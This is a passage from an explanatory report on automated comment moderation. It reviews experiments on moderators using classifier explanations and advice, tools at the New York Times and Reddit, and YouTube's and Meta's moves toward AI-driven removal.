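The total is the same as before, but the standard error falls from about 140 attacks to 104. A simple random sample would need nearly 3,600 labels instead of 2,000 to be as precise. A classifier that sorted the comments badly would save less work, but it wouldn't bias the estimate, because people supply all the labels.

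In simulations on the news comments, the best versions of this method saved up to half the labels. Wei and colleagues recommend bands that each hold the same number of comments. They also suggest labelling a few comments from each band first, then concentrating on large bands where attacks and harmless comments are most mixed. For six Reddit forums, they calculated that stratified sampling would cut the labels needed to estimate the share of personal attacks by 15% to 42%.

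Estimating recall also requires a record of why each comment was removed. Wei and colleagues didn't have one for Reddit, so they counted every removed comment as a personal attack, which makes their recall figures upper limits. The figure for r/legaladvice was 84%, but moderators there also remove many comments for being off topic, so the share of personal attacks caught may have been far lower.

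## Experiments with people reviewing comments

Unlike the simulated moderator, which was always right, real reviewers make mistakes, and what the software shows them can change both their decisions and how fast they work. Most experiments on these effects use people recruited through paid-task sites, who are easier to find than moderators but don't have moderators' daily practice with one set of rules.

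### Working moderators at Snapchat

In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested 25 experienced Snapchat moderators. Each judged 2,400 English posts from a public hate speech dataset. They saw a third of the posts as text alone, a third with the policy rule that the post had supposedly broken (a "generic explanation"), and a third with tags on the relevant words (a "structured explanation"). In "immigrants are parasites", the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

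| | Generic explanation | Structured explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 seconds | −1.34 seconds |
| Moderators who were significantly faster | 20% | 36% |
| Moderators who were significantly slower | 28% | 12% |
| Moderators who said they always used it | 8% | 60% |

The moderators took about 18 seconds per post, and the tags saved 7.4% of that time. In eight hours of uninterrupted work, a moderator could judge about 1,710 posts with the tags instead of 1,590. The generic explanations saved no time, and most moderators, who already knew the policy, said they looked at them only when in doubt or not at all.

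Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy, even on posts where the explanation was wrong. Three moderators were slower with the tags, but all three were given the tags in the first round, when the posts were still unfamiliar, and one reported ignoring them.

The tags were better than software could have produced at the time. People wrote them, and the researchers added errors so that 80% of posts had a correct explanation. The best published model for such tags had an F1 of only 0.53. Nine in ten posts in the experiment broke the policy. In a queue where most flagged comments are harmless, the tags would mostly mark harmless words, and moderators might soon ignore them too.

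### Highlighting the attacking words

Software can help moderators by highlighting the words that led a classifier to flag a comment. This should help most when a long complaint contains an insult. In *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018) built a model to highlight such words and trained it on the Wikipedia comments that Wulczyn and colleagues had labelled.

The model contains two neural networks that train together. The first marks some of the words in a comment, and the second receives only those words and predicts what share of annotators called the comment an attack. Training rewards accurate predictions but penalises every marked word, so the first network learns to mark only words that help the prediction.

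This has an unwanted effect on comments with several insults. In "You're an idiot, Martin. Read the article, you clown", "idiot" may be enough for an accurate prediction, so the penalty discourages marking "clown" as well. The highlighting would then show a moderator only part of what was wrong. If the site used it to explain a removal, the writer might conclude that "clown" was acceptable. In the researchers' test data, 29% of comments with an attack contained more than one.

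They therefore added a third network, the adversary, which makes its own prediction from the words left unmarked. Training now makes the following sum as small as possible for the first network:

(*p* − *y*)² + 0.0015*m* + 0.003*s* + (*q* − *q*₀)²

Here *y* is the true share of annotators who saw an attack, *p* is the prediction from the marked words, *m* is the number of marked words, and *s* is the number of switches between marked and unmarked text. The adversary's prediction is *q*, and its prediction from a blank text is *q*₀.

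Suppose "clown" is among the unmarked words, and the adversary predicts 0.80 from them, compared with 0.05 for a blank text. The last term is then 0.75², or 0.56. Marking "clown" adds one word and two switches, which add only 0.0075 to the loss, so the network learns to mark it.

Forty students highlighted the attacks in 1,089 comments for comparison with the model's highlighting. The model marked at least part of 87% of the attacks in the test set, but fewer than half of the passages it marked matched one the students had highlighted. Without the adversary, it still marked at least part of 86% of the attacks. The adversary's main effect was to raise the share of attacking words marked from 49% to 58%. The model still did poorly on sarcasm, which often has no attacking word to mark.

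The same researchers then tested whether highlighting helps people. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (2020), 480 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk each read 48 Wikipedia comments. They guessed what share of people would call each comment toxic, choosing from four ranges. The researchers picked many comments that the model had misjudged, to find out whether readers would notice. The model chose the right range only 37.5% of the time.

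| Help given | Right range chosen | Agreed with model | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments called toxic | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.16 |
| Highlighting | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.75 |
| Model's prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.87 |
| Both | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 9.95 |

Highlighting did not make people more accurate. On its own, it led them to miss more toxic comments but mislabel fewer harmless ones as toxic, presumably because they paid less attention to unmarked text. This supports the aim of marking every attack, since readers may assume unmarked words are harmless.

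Seeing the model's prediction slowed people down by 1.7 seconds per comment, perhaps because they had to reconcile it with their own view. The clear benefit of highlighting was that it removed this delay. Highlighting words from a fixed list worked about as well as using the neural network, so a small site may not need anything more elaborate.

Highlighting can't explain an insult that a comment only implies. In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) instead gave people a sentence that spelled out the prejudice behind a post. In a study with over 450 crowdworkers, sentences written by experts improved detection of subtly toxic posts by 7.2%, while those written by GPT-3.5, a language model since superseded, improved it by only 2.4%. *BiasX* dealt with stereotypes about groups. A similar note on a personal attack, such as "implies that Martin is stupid", might also help, but the experiment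 didn't test that.

### Accepting wrong advice

Overreliance means accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong, and the Mechanical Turk recruits who saw the model's predictions clearly did this. They agreed with the model more often, although the instructions warned that it was "not entirely reliable". They became more accurate on comments that the model had judged correctly and less accurate on the others, so their overall accuracy did not improve.

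The form of the advice can make a large difference. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) recruited 450 people in Germany through the research site Prolific. They were ordinary users reporting illegal posts, not moderators. Each looked through a made-up feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to choose which part of German law each illegal post broke.

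A third of the participants had no help, and another third saw one suggested answer with a short reason. The rest saw arguments for and against several possible answers, with none selected in advance. Everyone with help received correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on the other. For the wrong advice, the researchers either suggested the wrong law or gave that law the strongest supporting arguments.

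| | One suggested answer | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right law chosen when the advice was correct | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Right law chosen when the advice was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the advice was correct | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

When the advice was wrong, people who had to weigh arguments did far better than people given a single suggestion. They did slightly worse when the advice was correct, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Taking the figures at face value, people get more answers right overall by weighing arguments if the advice is wrong more than about 14% of the time. Below that rate, a single suggestion is faster and more accurate.

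Wrong suggestions misled people more when they named a closely related law than when they named one that had nothing to do with the post. The arguments helped most with the closely related ones. However, the arguments didn't improve the reasons people wrote for their reports, or make people less likely to demand removal when the advice pointed to too broad a law.

Few comment moderators could spend four minutes on a decision, but a shorter version might show them evidence without a verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this in fact-checking, on claims where the model was unsure. Showing raters only the evidence the model had found raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model was right, and did not lower it when the model was wrong. Other forms of help led raters to rely too much on the model.

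People can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) had 232 Prolific recruits judge the toxicity of conversations between people and chatbots, which are unlike arguments between readers. The recruits saw the verdict of one group of annotators and tried to predict the majority verdict. They were right 49.8% of the time with no further help and 48.2% of the time with a strong model's prediction. Accuracy rose to 60.9% when they instead saw cues chosen to supply information missing from the first verdict. Similarly, a moderator who already sees a toxicity score might learn more from a note that the comment quotes somebody else than from a second score.

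### Choosing in advance where to trust the model

In all these experiments, a person had to decide about every comment. Under conditional delegation, people instead choose in advance which kinds of comment to trust the model on. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) used keywords for this. If someone chooses the keyword "idiot", the system reports a comment only if it contains that word and the model also classifies it as toxic. An ordinary keyword filter would report every comment containing "idiot", including "I felt like an idiot when I found my keys".

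The researchers recruited 240 people on Mechanical Turk, few of whom knew much about moderation. Each wrote at least ten rules after searching through comments. Some saw the model's decisions as they searched, with or without an explanation, while others wrote ordinary keyword filters without a model. Half worked on Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data, and half on Reddit comments, which didn't.

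On both sites, the rules had higher precision than the model alone. They also had higher precision than the keyword filters on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, because the model was too weak there. Even at a threshold of 0.93, only 58% of the comments the model flagged on Reddit were toxic.

Some good rules were surprising, such as "you" on Wikipedia. It worked well because this model could usually distinguish insults from ordinary replies, which Claude Haiku later did badly on news comments. People can find such strengths by looking at a model's decisions, but those decisions can also mislead them. One common swear word was a reliable sign of toxicity on Wikipedia but not on Reddit. Over half of the people who saw the model's decisions on Reddit still chose that word as a filter, but it was not among the ten most popular filters for people who worked without the model.

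A list of the words that most influenced the model's output helped people write rules faster, but on Reddit it made the rules worse as a set. People seem to have copied words from the list without checking them.

The design favours precision over recall. The system ignores comments that contain none of the chosen words, so it would report "Martin, you obviously never learned to read" only if someone wrote a rule as broad as "you". Moderators who know their site might write better rules than the recruits did, but even they would struggle to list words for veiled insults.

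### Whether people and models find the same cases hard

Sending uncertain comments to a moderator works best if those comments are easier for people than for the model. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, compared 1,854 Americans recruited through Prolific with six reasoning models, language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. The participants and the models chose which post in each pair of invented social media posts was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Davidson made some pairs harder by varying the insults in the posts, then measured effort by how long people took and how much reasoning the models wrote.

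A pair was easy if one post contained a racist slur and the other contained no insult. It was hard if both contained the same slur, because the choice then depended on details such as the topic or the replies. People took 31% longer on these hard pairs than on others, and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more.

For single decisions, the correlation between the time people took and the length of the models' reasoning was only 0.15 to 0.19, partly because a person's time on a pair depends on many things besides difficulty, such as reading speed. When Davidson averaged the results for each combination of slurs, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. The length of a model's reasoning is therefore a much better guide to which kinds of case people find hard than to any particular case.

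How much a model reasons about a pair of posts also indicates where a person may disagree with it. On the 20% of pairs where a model reasoned least, it chose the same post as the person 75% to 95% of the time. On the 20% where it reasoned most, they agreed only 51% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

A site could therefore send moderators the comments that the model reasons about at length, but a person's decision on them may be no more reliable than the model's. The task had no right answers, and only one person judged each pair, so the study can't show whether people would have agreed with one another. If they would have disagreed, sending a hard comment to one moderator replaces one doubtful judgement with another, and the site might gain more from writing a clearer rule.

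### Softening the abuse that reviewers read

Reviewing flagged comments exposes moderators to concentrated abuse. Earlier studies reviewed in *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that blurring images or turning them grey reduced moderators' distress without making them less accurate. Text is harder to soften because the harm comes from its meaning.

HateBuffer covers the target of a hateful comment with a grey box and replaces offensive expressions with milder ones. In "Korea's downfall is once again caused by women", it hides "women" and changes "downfall" to "embarrassing moment". Its developers tested it on 80 Korean speakers in four groups of 20. Eleven of the 80 had some experience of moderating online communities. Each person decided whether to keep or delete each of 100 news comments, half of them hateful.

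| | Original text | Target hidden | Wording softened | Both, with originals on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average severity rating of hateful comments (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Mood before and after (−24 to 24) | 12.0, then 2.0 | 10.7, then 2.7 | 10.4, then 0.2 | 10.4, then −0.3 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| Recall | 62% | 54% | 67% | 71% |
| Minutes for 100 comments | 18.1 | 18.1 | 26.1 | 25.2 |

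People who read the softened comments found them less hateful, but their mood fell about as much as other participants' did, and they became no less tired. Most still believed that the softening had helped, and three-quarters of those who could not see the original text said it had protected their wellbeing. In interviews, some said it kept them from absorbing the commenters' opinions, while a participant who had read the originals began to wonder whether the baseball players being attacked had really done something wrong. An hour-long session may be too short for a benefit to show up in a mood questionnaire, and a modest benefit could easily go undetected in groups of 20.

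Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Recall was nine points higher in the last column than in the first, but this gap is only about one standard error, so it may well be due to chance.

The slowdown is much clearer. At these speeds, a reviewer would get through about 230 softened comments an hour, compared with 330 in their original wording. The researchers also chose the milder expressions by hand from a language model's suggestions, whereas a working site would have to rely on whatever the model produced.

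Hiding the target would be a particular problem with personal attacks. A moderator who sees only that somebody "is an idiot" can't tell whether the writer means Martin, a fictional character or himself, and would have to reveal the name before deciding.

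## Observation of sites where moderators use these tools

Moderators on a working site read whatever comments arrive, revise their rules when the news changes, and deal with the tool's mistakes for years, whereas reviewers in an experiment work for an hour or a few days on comments chosen for them. Logs, interviews and the sites' own accounts are good evidence of how moderators work but much weaker evidence of what the tool changed.

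### The New York Times

The Times launched its tool, Moderator, with Jigsaw in June 2017. According to Digiday's *How The New York Times moderates 12,000 comments a day*, Moderator learned from 16 million comments that the paper's staff had judged over ten years. It therefore predicted how likely a Times moderator was to reject a comment, which is more specific than predicting toxicity. It also suggested a reason for rejection, for instance that the comment was inflammatory.

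Moderators saw the comments as dots on a histogram, arranged by probability of rejection. They could read a sample from one part of the chart, then decide what to do with every comment in a band of scores. Nieman Lab's *The New York Times, with a little help from automation* (2017) gives the example of a team that checks the doubtful comments between 17% and 20%, then sets a rule to publish everything from 0 to 20%. The choice of upper limit mattered because, if the scores were accurate, a moderator would have rejected nearly one in five comments at the top of that band and hardly any at the bottom.

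Bassey Etim, then the paper's community editor, told Nieman Lab that the team looked at the tool's mistakes, considered how each might affect the community, and chose how to moderate each section of the paper. Moderation could be automated in sections with few rejected comments and left entirely to people in others.

At launch the tool approved about 20% of comments, according to Digital Trends. With 12,000 comments a day, that would have left each of the 14 moderators about 690 to read instead of 860. But the Times wanted to use the time saved to open more articles to comments, which brings in more comments.

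### More open articles, and a missing comparison

The paper planned to raise the share of articles open for comment from about 10% to 25%, and eventually to 80%. Etim told Poynter (2017) that the rest would probably stay closed, such as early reports of a crime, where readers might speculate about the culprit, and obituaries of notorious people.

A year later Adams (2018), in *New York Times*, reported that the paper had tripled the number of articles with comments. Adams was a product manager at Jigsaw, but an independent count broadly agrees. Rajadesingan analysed 79,824 articles from twelve months before the tool arrived and the matching months four years later. These are the estimated shares open for comment, adjusted for features such as the article's length and its page in the printed paper:

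| Articles | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| On contentious social issues, such as abortion | 11.9% | 26.9% |
| On other subjects | 8.8% | 24.8% |

The increase is large but leaves the Times far short of 80%. The count also contradicts *Reporting the Community Beat* (McInnis, Ajmani and colleagues, 2021), which says that the Times enabled comments on almost all articles in 2017. The biggest gains came in sections such as Crosswords & Games, Real Estate and Automobiles. Rajadesingan suggests that comments on social issues take a lot of human work even with the tool, partly because moderators have to check facts.

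The paper was also gaining subscribers quickly and might have opened some of these articles to comments without the tool. Comparing it with a similar newspaper that had no such tool would help to show how many. If that newspaper had gone from 9% to 19% over the same years, ten of the 16 percentage points the Times gained on articles about other subjects might have come without the tool, leaving only six to credit to it. This calculation assumes that, without the tool, both papers would have changed by the same amount.

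To check whether the published comments got worse, Rajadesingan also scored 120,000 of them with public classifiers trained on the Times's moderation decisions. The share flagged as an attack on another commenter was 19.8% before and 20.0% after, but this is weak evidence about personal attacks. When two people checked 200 comments by hand, the attack classifier was right about 80% of the time. It would be right about as often if the published comments contained no attacks and every flag was wrong. The share flagged as toxic rose from 1.9% to 2.9%.

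The study covers only published comments, so it can't show whether readers began to submit better or worse ones, or how many harmless comments the newspaper rejected.

### What the Times left to its moderators

McInnis and colleagues interviewed seven of the newspaper's moderators and found that, besides removing abuse, they investigated dubious claims, noticed new topics emerging in a discussion, and passed useful leads to journalists. Moderators also select good comments to display as examples.

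The New York Times moderators applied rules that a score for a single comment could not capture. In Community Signal's November 2018 interview *How The New York Times is Building Thoughtful Comment Sections*, Etim imagined a columnist who tells political opponents that their brains are goo. A reader could say the same back to the columnist, but not to another reader. Whether "your brains are goo" is acceptable therefore depends on the article and on who "you" is, and a classifier that receives only the comment has neither piece of information.

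Etim also warned that if models worked without trained people, they would keep silencing the same groups and executives would blame the model. At the time, Etim still managed a team of 14, the same size as before the paper opened more articles to comments. This fits the idea that the tool let a team of the same size cover more discussions, although the number of open articles doesn't show how many comments each person handled.

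The New York Times' current help page, *The Comments Section*, says that the paper's community team moderates comments "with the assistance of technology". It bans personal attacks on staff, other commenters and people in an article, and describes moderation decisions as subjective. It doesn't name the technology, so readers can't tell whether the paper still relies on Perspective, which closes at the end of 2026, or has already replaced it. Even since the tool's launch, the paper still doesn't open every article to comments, which it attributes to a shortage of staff.

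### Reddit's keyword rules and the work of correcting them

Reddit leaves most moderation to volunteers, who run each community, or subreddit, under its own rules. Their main automated tool, Automoderator, uses patterns that moderators write, such as a list of banned words, instead of learning from examples. It flags or removes whatever matches.

*Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), by Jhaver, Birman and colleagues, is the main early study of how moderators use these tools. The researchers interviewed 16 Reddit moderators and spent over a year moderating on the site themselves. Automoderator saved moderators a lot of routine work but also created new work, because they had to adjust its patterns and reverse wrongful removals. The researchers concluded that moderators needed better tools for checking how their rules performed.

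In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied logs of 4.3 million approvals and removals made in 24 subreddits before December 2022. Automated accounts took 44% of these actions, and some of their removals were mistakes. In one subreddit, a rule meant to catch a banned topic looked for the letters "tren" and removed a comment containing "entrenched". Elsewhere, a filter for "idiot" removed a comment whose writer was "scrolling comments like an idiot".

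When software acted first on a comment that moderators later disputed, it had removed the comment 95% of the time, and people usually restored it. It is unclear how often software acted first, because the paper's figures conflict. Software was involved in 46% of disputes by one count, but acted first in more than 90% by another.

The corrections cover only removals that somebody reviewed. In subreddits about politics, moderators rarely reversed removals by blunt filters such as the one for "idiot". They may have been content with the filter, or nobody may have checked.

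Automation also handles a smaller share of abuse than its overall volume suggests. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) counted 11.8 million explanations that Reddit users received after a removal. Bots posted 86% of them, mostly about account problems and formatting. Bots posted only 39% of the explanations about harmful or illegal content, a category broader than personal attacks.

### Learning from other communities' removals

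Keyword rules miss insults that nobody thought to list. To address this, Chandrasekharan, Gandhi and colleagues presented Crossmod, a system for Reddit, in 2019. It combined classifiers trained on past removals from 100 subreddits, one for each subreddit, so that each in effect predicted whether its own community would remove a new comment.

Knowing how many classifiers agree helps a moderator. If 90 of them would remove "You're an idiot, Martin" but only 30 would remove "Only an idiot would believe that, Martin", a strict community could act on both and a lenient one only on the first. A small subreddit also benefits from moderation decisions made in other communities. The drawback is that classifiers trained on the other 99 communities may flag a joke specific to one community as an offence.

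In a test with comments from two very large subreddits, four moderators said they would have removed 95.3% of the comments that Crossmod flagged. Nearly all of those comments were still online. The existing moderation may have missed them, or moderators may be stricter when a researcher asks about one comment at a time. A test on existing threads can't distinguish between these explanations or show how the tool would have affected moderators' daily work.

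### How often moderators disagree

Crossmod treats past removals as the right answers, as the Times's tool did. That works less well if moderators of the same community would decide the same case differently. Alipour and colleagues report that one case in seven was disputed, meaning that at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on the same comment or post.

That figure is probably too high as a share of comments. The paper counts actions, 578,251 out of 4.27 million, and a disputed comment has at least two actions by definition, so at most about 289,000 of the 3.7 million comments in the logs, or 8%, were disputed. On the other hand, a dispute appears in the logs only if a second moderator looked at the comment and acted. Most comments got a single decision, and nobody knows how many of those a colleague would have reversed.

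Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but 5% of undisputed ones, and hate speech and harassment were also more common among disputed cases. Spam and formatting led to fewer disputes. The 24 subreddits had all chosen to publish their logs and were mostly political or controversial, so disagreement may well be less common in calmer communities.

Disagreement among moderators limits what a model trained on their decisions can learn and how well anyone can measure its accuracy. Suppose each moderator disagrees with the team's settled view on 5% of comments, independently of the others. Two moderators will then disagree with each other on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of comments. A model that always matched the team's view would still appear wrong on 5%, because each test label comes from one person. The Wikipedia researchers could average ten annotators' labels, but a moderation log usually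 contains one decision per comment.

The unreviewed automated removals are a more serious problem. If they go into the training data as correct decisions, the new model will learn to copy the "idiot" filter, including its mistakes.

Alipour and colleagues also tested six language models, none of them among the strongest available now. Each model received the comment with the community's description and rules, and had to approve or remove it. The best, Llama 70B, had an average F1 over the two outcomes of 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and about 0.51 on disputes between people, which is hardly better than guessing.

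To find out whether the disputed comments were harder in themselves, the researchers measured how much the text helped a trained model predict the final decision:

value of the text = log₂(probability given the text) − log₂(probability without it)

When a comment is removed, its text is worth 0.68 bits if it raises the probability of removal from 0.5 to 0.8, and −0.74 bits if it misleadingly lowers the probability to 0.3. The text was worth less in disputes between people than in undisputed human decisions. It was worth more where people had overruled software, which suggests that many of the software's mistakes were obvious.

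The researchers conclude that better models may not be enough for disputed cases. Their tests support this only for models that don't see the surrounding thread. About 40% of the comments in the logs were there because moderators had put the whole thread under review, and the text of a single comment can't explain that decision.

They also report that more experienced moderators tend to correct less experienced ones, but the average gap in experience was 51 days, which is small among people who often serve for years.

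### Sending likely disagreements to a panel

Koshy, Choi and colleagues designed Venire (2024) to send comments that moderators are likely to disagree about to several people instead of one. It identifies these comments with a model trained on the community's logs. This differs from sending moderators the comments that a classifier is unsure about, because in Yadav's simulation the classifier's confidence did not predict which comments people disagree about.

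A panel of moderators can reduce errors on difficult comments with little extra work. If each moderator gets 20% of these comments wrong, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time. Sending 50 of every 1,000 comments to three moderators instead of one adds 100 decisions, or 10% more work. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because moderators who share a community's assumptions will make some of the same mistakes.

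Koshy and colleagues found that Venire made decisions more consistent and revealed hidden disagreements. It also helped moderators decide difficult cases with more confidence in sessions where they talked through real cases while using it. The researchers did not test whether a volunteer team would keep up the extra work for months.

### Inside the review queue

*Think about it like you're a firefighter*, a 2025 survey of 110 Reddit moderators, found that 58% consulted colleagues while reviewing reports. One said they sometimes left a comment for somebody else to review because it was "better to wait than to act too fast and regret it".

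One moderator usually cleared the queue in under ten minutes when it held fewer than 150 items, or about four seconds each. But 84% of the moderators said they left the queue at least sometimes to look for more context, most often the rest of the conversation. Others checked the writer's history, since a borderline joke looks different coming from someone who has been baiting people for weeks. Reddit had already added panels that show some of this information beside the queue, but moderators with access to them still looked elsewhere.

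The survey's title comes from a moderator who treats reports as smoke alarms. Several reports close together probably mean a bigger problem, so that moderator deals with the whole thread first and returns to the single reports later. This approach suits the Wikipedia data, in which attacks were clustered. A queue that ranks each comment separately by score would split up these clusters.

Moderators also lose time to problems with the queue that a more accurate classifier would not solve. Three-quarters had worked on an item at the same time as a colleague, often finding out only when they tried to ban someone the colleague had already banned. An item also disappears from the queue after the first action, even if the moderator still wants to lock the thread.

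The queue is the only place where moderators can systematically review comments that Automoderator has held back. If they neglect it, harmless comments stay hidden, so some moderators review the held comments before readers' reports.

All of this comes from moderators' own descriptions, which may make their work sound more orderly than it is. The researchers found communities to contact through forums where moderators discuss moderation, so the survey probably over-represents moderators who take a particular interest in the work.

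### Forecasting a hostile turn

The tools described so far act only after someone posts the offending comment. In *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions*, Schluger, Chang and colleagues (2022) studied Wikipedia moderators who try to step in earlier, and showed them a prototype that forecasts which conversations will turn hostile.

Suppose Dana asks Martin where he got a figure. Martin replies, "Read the article before you comment," and Dana answers, "I did. Did you?" A detector should give all three comments low scores, because none is a personal attack. A forecasting model processes the comments in order, estimates the probability, say 0.7, that a later comment will be an attack, and updates the estimate after each new reply.

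Unlike a detection, a forecast gives a moderator nothing to delete yet, and if the 0.7 is accurate, three in ten such conversations will stay civil. Punishing Dana or Martin would be unfair, but a moderator could watch the page or post a calming reply. The moderators whom Schluger and colleagues interviewed already did such things without software. The prototype ranked ongoing conversations by risk to help them choose where to look, and they saw both strengths and drawbacks in it.

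Forecasts are also harder to check once people act on them. If a moderator steps in and no attack follows, either the moderator prevented it or the forecast was wrong. A site could find out whether stepping in early prevents attacks by leaving a random selection of high-risk conversations alone and comparing their outcomes with those of the conversations where moderators stepped in. Interviews about a prototype can't show this.

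### Control, reasons and local rules

Moderators in very different settings want similar things from these tools. Interview studies that Rajadesingan reviews found that moderators strongly preferred software that supports a decision over software that makes it. They wanted to see the reasons for a judgement and to be able to overrule it. They were glad to hand over routine removals but doubted that software could handle borderline comments or new kinds of abuse.

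Moderators may care even more about control than about accuracy. *Altruism as Infrastructure* (Taposhi, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Kuo and colleagues of 26 people who moderate Facebook groups, who cared most about keeping the final decision when using automated tools. But one moderator in the Reddit survey, who helps run two communities with millions of members each, relied heavily on Automoderator and custom AI systems and advised others to "automate moderation away" and spend their time building the community.

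The Snapchat moderators mostly ignored explanations that repeated a policy they already knew, and they worked faster only when tags marked the relevant words. To be useful, a reason probably has to point to something in the comment or include a fact the moderator would otherwise have to look up, such as earlier warnings to the writer.

The hardest request to meet with a general score is for a tool that fits local rules. The Times needed millions of its own decisions to train its tool. Small communities have written keyword lists instead, with the results that Alipour and colleagues describe. The language models in their test did poorly even when given each community's written rules.

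There is limited evidence that these tools save moderators time. The Times roughly tripled the number of articles open to comments with a team of about the same size. On Reddit, automated accounts took nearly 1.9 million logged actions, and people disputed decisions on fewer than 300,000 comments, so the software probably saved far more work than it created. But neither case includes a measurement of moderators' time with and without the tool, and unchecked removals save time even when they are wrong.

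Moderators also trade speed for control, since deciding every comment personally means reading every comment. The Times compromised by having its moderators keep control of the rules for each band and section but give up some individual decisions. A site could test such an arrangement by using it in randomly chosen sections or weeks, then comparing moderators' hours and the mistakes a second reader finds with those from the remaining sections or weeks.

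## The record of automated removal

In March 2020 YouTube began sending many of its human reviewers home because of the pandemic. For several months its software removed large numbers of videos that a person would normally have checked first. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose this, knowing that some of the videos would be harmless, because limiting removals to what its remaining staff had time to review would have left more harmful videos up.

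### YouTube without its reviewers

The counts in this table come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020), and the percentages are calculated from them.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
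| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Comments removed | 694 million | 2.1 billion |

Wrongful removals increased. According to YouTube, reviewers in an ordinary quarter found that millions of videos flagged by the software broke no rule. With fewer reviewers, some videos like these were removed. YouTube accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety in particular, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

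The size of the increase is much harder to establish. The 161,000 reinstated videos are a minimum for the number removed by mistake, because the owners of about 97% of the removed videos never appealed. If the unappealed removals had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, the software would have removed more than 5 million videos by mistake. That figure is surely far too high, since owners with a good case are more likely to appeal than spammers are. The range is so wide that the appeals can't show whether the software was wrong about one removal in 70 or one in five.

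YouTube also gave people less reason to appeal by no longer issuing strikes, its formal penalties against a channel, for most videos removed without human review. This was a sensible way to limit the harm from mistakes, but it probably left more of them uncorrected.

Even less is known about the removed comments. Software detected 99.6% of the 2.1 billion comments that YouTube removed, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020), and Social Media Today reported that more than 80% of the removals were for spam or harassment. The appeal and reinstatement figures cover only videos. The number of removed comments could have tripled because of a wave of spam, a lower threshold for removal or both, and the totals don't show which. A commenter may also never notice a removal, whereas someone who has lost a video usually will.

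Facebook lost many of its reviewers at the same time but removed less. Tubefilter cites a report by the news site Protocol that Facebook's removals of suicide-related content fell by 79% and its removals for child sexual abuse by almost half. Such material is unlikely to have become that much rarer in three months, so more of it probably stayed up. Losing reviewers therefore led to more wrongful removals at YouTube and more missed violations at Facebook. In September, Tubefilter (2020) reported that YouTube was bringing human reviewers back.

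### Meta's change in 2026

In March 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would rely less on outside contractors to enforce its rules and more on new AI systems (Meta, 2026). Unlike YouTube, which automated removals in an emergency, Meta is making this change by choice. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new systems use large language models. Meta said it would introduce each system only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods, and that people would keep making the most complex and consequential decisions.

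By June, language models had already replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Wallace's *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (2026). Meta aimed to automate at least 90% of requests for some kinds of violation by the end of the year. Another summary of the report, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), adds that the change could save the company billions of dollars a year. These savings give Meta a strong reason to automate even where accuracy is no better.

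*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises what Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026. They called the result "a mess" and said that the systems often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and took down posts that broke no rule. Some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size, and users had more trouble getting mistakes corrected.

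Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people, on average, and found 10% more violations. These figures cover all kinds of content, not only attacks in comments. In March, Meta published early results by category for scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation. For sexual solicitation, the systems caught twice as much as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta gave no such result for bullying or harassment.

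### What would settle the disagreement

An average improvement can hide a decline in one category. Suppose Meta tested people and an AI system on the same 1,000 posts, most of them about scams, and counted these mistakes:

| Mistakes | People | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| On scams | 80 | 57 |
| On harassment | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 87 |

An AI system could make 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more on harassment. There is no evidence that Meta's results follow this pattern, but the published average is consistent with it.

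If the 13% is a reduction in the share of removals that are wrong, the number of wrongful removals will still rise if the systems remove over 15% more content than people did. Finding 10% more violations would bring them most of the way to that threshold.

To check Meta's claim, outsiders would need results for each kind of violation and each language, from posts that people and the AI system had judged separately. They would also need to know who decided the correct answers and which reviewers the system had outperformed. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares its systems with its most experienced reviewers, who would be harder to outperform than newly hired contractors.

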